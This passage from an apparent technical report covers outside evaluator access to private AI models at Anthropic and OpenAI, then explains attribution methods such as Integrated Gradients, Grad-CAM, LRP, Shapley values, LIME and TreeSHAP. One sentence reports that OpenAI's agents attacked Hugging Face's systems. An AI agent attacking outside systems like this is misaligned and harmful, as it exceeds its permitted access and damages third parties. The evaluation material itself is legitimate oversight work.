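- bypassing of its safety measures
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

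One report rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, including queries, model internals and training data. It also assigns safeguards to developers, evaluators or both. Experts from AI companies took part in the workshops behind the report, and Google supported the project. The ratings are only indicative, but they could help a company decide which safeguards a particular request needs, instead of refusing all access to internals.

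Attackers can target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. The damage could have been greater if the key had given access to a private model's internals.

Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards that other industries already use. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts with only the permissions they need, log their activity, require non-disclosure agreements and keep the most sensitive material in on-site rooms. Evaluators can run some white-box tools through an API without receiving the weights. These measures take staff time, so Charnock and colleagues also suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms that reduce negotiation.

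Researchers have concluded that companies can probably manage the risks of giving evaluators access to private models, but some of the technology is still immature. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could let an evaluator test a model without exposing its secrets, but all parties have to be online at the same time. Other privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

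### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). His promise followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems.

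Anthropic began giving METR such access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The company therefore lets evaluators examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

Six METR employees have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers need approval to publish.

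OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering resources including source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) describe how the terms differ between the evaluators.

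| Evaluator | Company | Work and access | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessment with access to internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
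| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | No public definition of its "deep access" |
| METR | OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and testing, and monitoring records | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
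| Transluce | OpenAI | Review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Critics argue that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

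Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the companies. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before the two agreed to work together.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the most relevant to explanation methods. Goodfire's researchers will use their own interpretability software to study OpenAI's models during training. Their access includes internal signals from the training process, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. These signals probably include activations, but the public descriptions do not specify whether Goodfire can also compute gradients or change the model's internal state. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's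 researchers, though it plans to publish some.

The list of METR's access at OpenAI covers samples and records but doesn't mention activations or gradients. At Anthropic, the ban on information about architecture could make activations hard to share, since their dimensions reveal part of the architecture.

These agreements cover selected organisations and do not give other researchers an interface for requesting gradients or activations from a closed model. They can explain the closed model only through the outputs its API returns, or study the internals of an open-weight model instead. Studying an open-weight model permits more methods, but the results may not hold for the closed model.

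## Computing scores from gradients

An interface that can read gradients can score every feature of an input at once. It uses backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn, which works backwards from the output and computes how a small change in each earlier number would affect the output. To explain a prediction, the interface continues this computation back to the input without changing the weights. One forward and one backward pass score every pixel in a photograph, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each region it hides.

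### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the target score f at the input x has one entry per feature:

gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Entry i of the gradient is the rate at which the target score changes when feature i increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If the entry is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.03. This approximation may not hold for larger changes.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps for an image classifier. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A linear function approximates a deep network near any one image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. Each pixel's score was the largest absolute gradient among its red, green and blue values. They also used the maps to locate objects in a competition, although their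 network had never trained on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against the winner's 29.9 percent. The result shows that the gradients contained some information about where the objects were, but the test did not check individual pixels' scores.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input takes as much computation as the plain gradient. In a linear model it gives each feature's contribution to the output, so it returned 30 and 10 for the earlier model 3a + 10b. But a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the software stores black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They add that a crisp edge in such a map may come from the photograph rather than the gradients.

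Plain gradient maps often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. They changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the classifier still labelled it correctly, yet the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ,

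where each εₖ is random Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. At that setting SmoothGrad costs about 50 times as much as the plain gradient.

The *SmoothGrad* paper judged its maps by eye, so its results show that the method produces cleaner pictures, but not more faithful ones. The noise added to the input can also push pixels outside the valid range, for example to values darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to the map, and estimates its share at up to 12.6 percent in one experiment.

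### When the output flattens

The model f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) has one feature. As x increases from a baseline of 0 to the input x = 1, the output climbs steeply at first and then levels off, rising from 0 to about 0.993. The feature accounts for all of this rise.

At x = 1, the gradient, 5exp(−5x), is only about 0.034, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad gives about 0.038 with 10 percent noise and 0.056 with 20 percent, which are still small because the noisy copies stay mostly on the flat part of the curve. These numbers describe the local slope correctly, but someone who read them as the feature's contribution would conclude that the feature hardly mattered.

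This problem, called saturation, occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's output as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the photograph itself doesn't reflect most of the rise.

### Integrated Gradients and the completeness gap

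Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the score

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the model's input changes from the baseline to the real input. In the example, the integral of 5exp(−5α) over this range is 1 − exp(−5), or about 0.993, which equals the total rise in the model's output.

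The same is true for many features. By the chain rule, the slope of f along the line is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for that feature. Integrating the slope from x′ to x gives f(x) − f(x′), which is why the method guarantees completeness.

Software can't usually compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at m points along the line. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, though the software can process many points in one batch. The example works out as follows with four points, one at the middle of each quarter of the line.

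| α | Gradient, 5exp(−5α) |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2.676 |
| 0.375 | 0.767 |
| 0.625 | 0.220 |
| 0.875 | 0.063 |
| Average | 0.931 |

The score falls short of the true rise by about 0.062. The interface can detect this without knowing the exact integral, because it can run the model on the input and the baseline and compare:

completeness gap = Σφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x′)] ≈ 0.931 − 0.993 = −0.062.

The position of the points also affects the gap. The formula in the original paper puts each point at the end of its interval instead of the middle. With four points this gives 0.499, about half the correct answer. With 20 points the size of the gap is about 0.12, compared with 0.003 for midpoints. An interface that reports only the number of steps therefore omits the position of the points, which a reader needs to reproduce the scores.

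Researchers report the gap in different units. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the plain difference for each input, as above. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining Earth-system models, divides this difference by the real change in output, which makes the example's gap −6.2 percent. Percentages are easier to compare between inputs, but they become huge when the target score is nearly the same at the input and the baseline. It seems safest to return the plain difference and both target scores, so that anyone can calculate the percentage.

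*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap measures the numerical error in the total. The gap does not measure the error in each score. *GNN-VIEW* adds a second check, the correlation between the scores computed with m steps and those computed with 2m. A low correlation means the pattern of scores is still changing as the number of steps increases.

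More steps won't always close the gap. Some variants give certain parts of the line more weight than others, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that such weighting generally breaks completeness. For those variants, a gap may come from the method's definition.

### Choosing a baseline

Completeness holds for any baseline, but changing the baseline can change the scores substantially. Sarpong and Commey use the model x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in output from different starting points.

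Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), any feature equal to its baseline value scores zero. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no credit, even if they make up most of a killer whale that the classifier has correctly identified. The problem can be worse in medicine. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. A baseline of all zeros would give blood sugar no credit for the model's prediction of high risk.

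Zero baselines still have advantages. They are simple, and an image classifier's score for a black image is often close to zero, so the attributions can be read as shares of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend all-zero embeddings for text. No real text has such embeddings, but training tends to give unimportant words small ones, so zero can reasonably represent a word that doesn't matter. They warn that a near-zero target score doesn't guarantee a good baseline. A picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the altered picture.

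A mean baseline suits tabular data, where people often want to compare, for example, one applicant with the average applicant. But the average of many inputs may not resemble any of them. The average of a large collection of photographs is a uniform grey image, so pixels of that same grey get no credit.

Blurring the input keeps its rough layout and colours while removing detail, which matches how people think of missing visual information. But pixels similar to their neighbours hardly change when blurred, so the scores favour edges and fine textures over smooth areas.

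Sampled baselines avoid reliance on one reference. The software draws many baselines, either random images or real training examples, and averages the scores. When it also samples a random point α on each line, the method is called expected gradients:

φᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

With multiple baselines, no single colour automatically scores zero. The scores add up to the target score at the input minus the average target score over the baselines. They take more samples to converge than those from Integrated Gradients with one baseline, and the user has to choose which examples to draw the baselines from.

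*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. Random images and training examples did better than most other baselines. Blurred baselines also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the test may favour baselines that resemble its method of removal. The article does not name a best baseline, and researchers who compared baselines on tabular data also found that none was best in every case.

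*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes an ideal baseline for medical data. It would have a neutral prediction and differ from the patient's data only in the features responsible for the patient's prediction, so those features would get all the credit. In practice, building this baseline would require first finding out which features those are.

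### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using a convolutional network's internal activations. The last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of each feature map Aᵏ, then average over the map's Z cells to get a weight:

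wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

The software then enlarges this map to the size of the image. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, since it stops at the last convolutional layer. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, but it depends on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights a different animal for each label. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produces nearly the same picture for both labels. It also fails tests in which researchers randomise a model's weights.

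Averaging gradients across a feature map can hide evidence. If the gradient is +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half, the map's weight is zero and it disappears from the result, although the logit depends on both halves. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient. Setting negative values to zero also removes regions that counted against the class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score at the output and passes it back through the network. The basic rule divides each unit's relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

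Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the target score rather than to its difference from a baseline. The denominator can come close to zero, so a common version adds a small constant ε to it, which slightly changes the total.

LRP is closely related to the simpler methods. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that several gradient methods are equivalent under certain conditions. For example, LRP with the ε rule reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without bias terms. For transformers, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as the input times a modified gradient, in one backward pass.

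Users still need to know which rules the software applied. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only in the attention blocks and skipped the other main component of each layer.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | Typical cost | Guarantees | Does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
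| Plain gradient | 1 backward pass | Zero for features the model ignores; equal scores for models with equal outputs | Completeness; a non-zero score for a feature that changed the output |
| Gradient times input | 1 backward pass | The same, plus completeness for linear models with a zero baseline | Completeness for other models; credit for features equal to zero |
| SmoothGrad, signed | About 50 backward passes | With enough samples, the gradient of a smoothed version of the model | Completeness; a remedy for saturation |
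| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 backward passes | Completeness, with enough steps; the plain gradient's two guarantees | The right baseline; the only reasonable division of credit |
| Grad-CAM | Part of 1 backward pass | A map of positive evidence in one layer | Completeness; detail at the level of pixels |
| LRP | 1 modified backward pass | A total equal to the target score, if the rules preserve it | Equal scores for models with equal outputs |

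Sundararajan and colleagues present two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. Sarpong and Commey say the standard LRP rules treat equivalent models equally in certain architectures, but this counterexample shows that this does not hold in general.

Integrated Gradients has the strongest guarantees in the table. Its inventors claimed that it was the only method with a short list of desirable properties, but others found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They give four sets of properties, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a given class of methods.

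A user who doesn't insist on those properties can reasonably prefer another answer. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. Switching the numbers from 0 to their real values one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each number half. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

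### Practical settings

**Logit or probability.** It is usually better to compute gradients of the logit. In a model with two classes, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.12 for the invented film review, where p is 0.86, and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so confident predictions get tiny scores. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains logits for this reason. Switching from logits to probabilities doesn't change the ranking of features with two classes, but it can with more. Probabilities make sense when readers need scores in percentage points. Integrated Gradients can then handle the small gradients at confident predictions if it uses enough steps.

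**Number of steps.** Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. *GNN-VIEW* found that the gap still varied widely at 4 steps and used 64 for a case study. A sensible procedure is to start with about 50 steps and double the number until the gap is small and the individual scores stop changing.

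**Signed or absolute scores.** A score's sign is informative when it has a consistent meaning, as with handwritten digits that are always white on black. In ordinary photographs, the sign can depend on the background. For example, gradients may be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values in such cases.

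The order of operations also affects the result. If a pixel's three colour values score +2, −2 and 0, adding them gives 0, while taking the largest absolute value gives 2. Taking absolute values also breaks completeness. The interface should therefore store the signed score for every colour value and convert the scores only for display. It should also cap the highest scores only for display, often at the 99th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest of the heatmap look black.

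## Computing scores by removing parts of the input

Removal methods hide part of an input and measure how the target score changes. Unlike gradient methods, they work on decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) classifies 26 removal methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the effects. Methods that differ in these choices can even give opposite answers about whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

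### Hiding one feature at a time

Occlusion, the simplest removal method, scores each feature by how far the target score falls when the software hides only that feature:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

With d features, this takes d + 1 calls to the model. A fixed replacement involves no random sampling, so the same input always gets the same scores.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied occlusion to photographs by sliding a grey square across them. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball", because a tennis ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest activation therefore didn't identify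 the part of the image that mattered most to the output.

The amount of computation depends on how far the square moves at each step. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a square 35 pixels wide that moves 7 pixels at a time has 784 positions. If it moves one pixel at a time, it has 36,100.

Implementations also report the drop in score in different ways. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) divides each drop by the original score, then rescales the whole map so that it sums to 1. After this rescaling, a map can look the same whether hiding the regions changed the score a lot or hardly at all.

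### The two words "not good"

Suppose a review classifier gives these positive scores to a two-word review and its partial versions.

| Words present | Positive score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.2 |

Occlusion starts from the full phrase, which scores 0.2. Removing "not" raises the score to 0.9, so "not" gets −0.7. Removing "good" raises it to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.2.

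Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the software starts from the empty phrase instead, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
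| "good", then "not" | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Both calculations are correct, but "good" counts against the review under occlusion and for it under Shapley values. The results differ because the words interact. On its own, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 and "good" raises it by 0.4. If these effects added up, the phrase would score 0.8. It scores 0.2, so combining the words lowers the score by a further 0.6. Occlusion attributes this whole drop to each word, because removing either one breaks up the phrase. Shapley values split it equally between them.

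This is also why the occlusion scores add up to −0.9, although the whole phrase lowers the score by only 0.3. The Shapley values add up to −0.3, as completeness requires.

Occlusion can also give too little credit. If a review contains "superb" twice and either copy alone raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, removing one copy leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives both copies zero. Shapley values give each copy 0.2.

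The most useful fact about "not good" is that "good" has opposite effects with and without "not", which a single number per word doesn't show. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which also scores groups of features. Applied to pairs, it would return −0.1 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.6 for the two together.

### Shapley values with many features

Write v(S) for the target score when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

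φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the change when i joins them.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed these values as a common standard under the name SHAP. It proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't determine what to put in place of the absent features.

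For smooth models, Shapley values approach the Integrated Gradients scores if the software splits each feature's change into many tiny steps and treats each step as a separate feature. Without the splitting, the two usually differ. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that cubes the sum of two numbers. At the input (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients scores are 180 and 36, and the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

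Exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^d subsets. That is 64 for a six-word review and more than a million for 20 features, which Sarpong and Commey treat as roughly the practical limit. Beyond it, the software can draw M random orders and average the changes. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is

standard error = s / √M,

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's change from one order to another. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. For "good", s is 0.3. With four random orders the standard error is 0.15, and the estimate has the wrong sign 31 percent of the time. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.03, and a wrong sign is very unlikely.

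The completeness check can't detect this error. For any single order, the changes in the model's output add up to the difference between its outputs on the full and the empty input, so even an estimate from one order passes.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME also uses random subsets, but fits a line to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a text into words, or an image into patches of similar pixels. The software gives more weight to altered versions z that are close to the original, and chooses the linear function g that minimises

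Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is the distance from the original input, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitted coefficients are the scores. To keep the explanation short, the software usually allows only a fixed number of features to have non-zero coefficients.

LIME's kernel width can change a score's sign. Suppose LIME samples each version of "not good" once, and each hidden word multiplies a version's weight by the same factor.

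| Factor per hidden word | Score for "not" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions count equally) | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Close to 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

A very narrow kernel reproduces occlusion. Equal weights reproduce the Shapley values here, but only because the input has two features.

LIME doesn't guarantee completeness. With equal weights, its line predicts 0.35 for the full phrase, although the model's score is 0.2. This misfit is worth reporting because it shows that no weighted sum of the two words describes the model well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit on the sampled versions and showing it to the user. They also point out that some behaviour can't be explained by any choice of patches. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which hiding patches doesn't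 reveal.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a fault in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

The paper that introduced LIME reports that explaining a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining an image classifier took about ten minutes per prediction. It describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Repeating the calculation with new random samples is an easy way to check how much sampling noise affects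 the explanation for a particular input.

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression to compute Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee replace LIME's weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where k is the number of features present and C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. In a six-word review, a version with one or five words gets a weight of 1/6, a version with two or four words gets 1/24, and a version with three words gets 1/36. A nearly empty review therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME would give it little weight.

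The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full inputs. In practice, the software forces the fitted line to match the model's score on both, which guarantees completeness even when it samples few versions of the input. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it is run on every subset. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model calls than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy.

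### TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling. It reads the structure of each tree and keeps track of all the subsets together as it moves from the root to the leaves. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows in proportion to

T × L × D²,

for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. With 500 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the product is about 1.2 million. With 30 features, direct calculation would need more than a billion subsets.

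TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version fills in absent features from a reference dataset. When the tree splits on an absent feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. The two versions return different scores when features are correlated, so the scores are exact only for the chosen way of handling absent features.

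The table compares how many model calls each method needs, assuming a fixed replacement for absent features. If the software averages over several replacements, such as 100 rows from a reference dataset, it has to run the model on each one for every subset. KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets and 100 rows therefore takes 200,000 calls.

| Method | Model calls for d features | Error from sampling | Completeness |
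|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | d + 1 | None | No |
| LIME | One per sampled version | Yes | No |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | None | Yes |
| Shapley values from M orders | About M × d | Falls as 1/√M | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | One per sampled subset | Yes | Yes, by constraint |
| TreeSHAP | None, but needs the trees | None | Yes |

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models can't accept an input with a part missing, so the software has to replace whatever it removes. To hide a loan applicant's income, for example, it has to substitute another value.

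| Replacement | Definition of v(S) | What fills the income column |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | f(x_S, x′) | One reference value, such as the average income |
| Independent | Average of f(x_S, X′) over the data | Incomes of randomly chosen applicants |
| Conditional | Average of f(X) where X_S = x_S | Incomes of applicants who match this one in the columns still present |

Here x_S means the observed values of the features in S. Independent and conditional replacement give the same scores if the features are independent, but the scores can differ widely if the features are correlated.

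An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference. A model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, but returns only the first, so f = x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have a mean of 0. In the input being explained, both are 1.

| Features present | Independent v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
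| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The two methods differ in the row for x₂. Independent replacement fills in x₁ without using x₂, so x₁ keeps its average of 0. With conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1 and x₂ gets half of the credit, even though the model never uses x₂.

Researchers use conflicting names for these options. Many call independent replacement "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for replacements that follow the causal structure of the data, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calls "causal". Someone who reads only the word "interventional" therefore can't tell which calculation the software performed. If changing an applicant's education would also change her income, the causal version adjusts her income when it replaces her education.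 This requires knowledge of real causes that most users don't have.

### The dispute over correlated features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it with independent replacement because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent replacement. The inputs cause the model's output, whatever the causal relations between the real things they describe, so measuring the effect of one input requires setting it without changing the others. An attribution of 0.5 to x₂ in the example would therefore be a mistake.

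They also compared the two on linear models, taking each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct score. Independent replacement had smaller errors. But independent replacement computes exactly this formula for a linear model, so treating the formula as correct presupposes that independent replacement is the right method.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional replacement needs other cases that match the input, and with continuous measurements there may be none. If every value in a patient's record is unique, keeping even one feature leaves that patient as the only match. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be to count.

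When Sundararajan and Najmi tested a linear model that used three of the ten features in a diabetes dataset, conditional replacement also gave credit to the other seven. They prefer a fixed baseline, which can also be chosen to suit the purpose of the scores. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with her own age gives age no credit, so the scores go to things she can change. An auditor looking for age discrimination would need a baseline with a different age.

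*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional replacement. Independent replacement combines values from different cases, so the model runs on inputs that may never occur, where its behaviour can be erratic. Faithfulness tests that delete features have the same problem.

Frye and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from synthetic examples, each with 20 readings that normally agree. In the outliers, the first five disagree with the rest. A detector identified all the outliers, and the researchers checked whether the five odd readings received the five highest scores. Independent replacement failed this check in a quarter of cases with little noise and two-thirds with the most noise, because the replacements themselves created new outliers. Conditional replacement failed far less often, but the researchers had generated the data and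 could draw from the exact conditional distribution. With real data, users have to estimate that distribution, for example by training a second model.

In another experiment, on hidden discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. They then retrained it with a penalty for changing its prediction when someone's recorded sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 percent of the data. The overall score for sex fell to zero with independent replacement, but with conditional replacement the scores stayed similar to those for the original network.

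The zero score fairly describes how the new network treats the sex column. But it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether predictions still differed between men and women, because the network could infer much of the same information from other columns. The auditor could compare the predictions for men and women without using attribution.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and test this on two tasks:

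- **Loans.** They ranked each applicant's features by score and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. Rankings from independent replacement reduced the predicted risk of default much more. This suits someone asking what would change the model's decision, although the test moved each feature separately, and a real applicant's finances tend to change together.
- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others that carried the same information.

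Even for the genes, training a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, gave similar results with independent replacement. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Fixed or independent replacement seems the better default for an interface meant to explain a model, because a feature that the model ignores gets no credit. If features are strongly correlated, the interface could also return the conditional scores. In the example with two equal features, the change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) would show the reader how much of the credit depends on the correlation.

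### Choosing the settings

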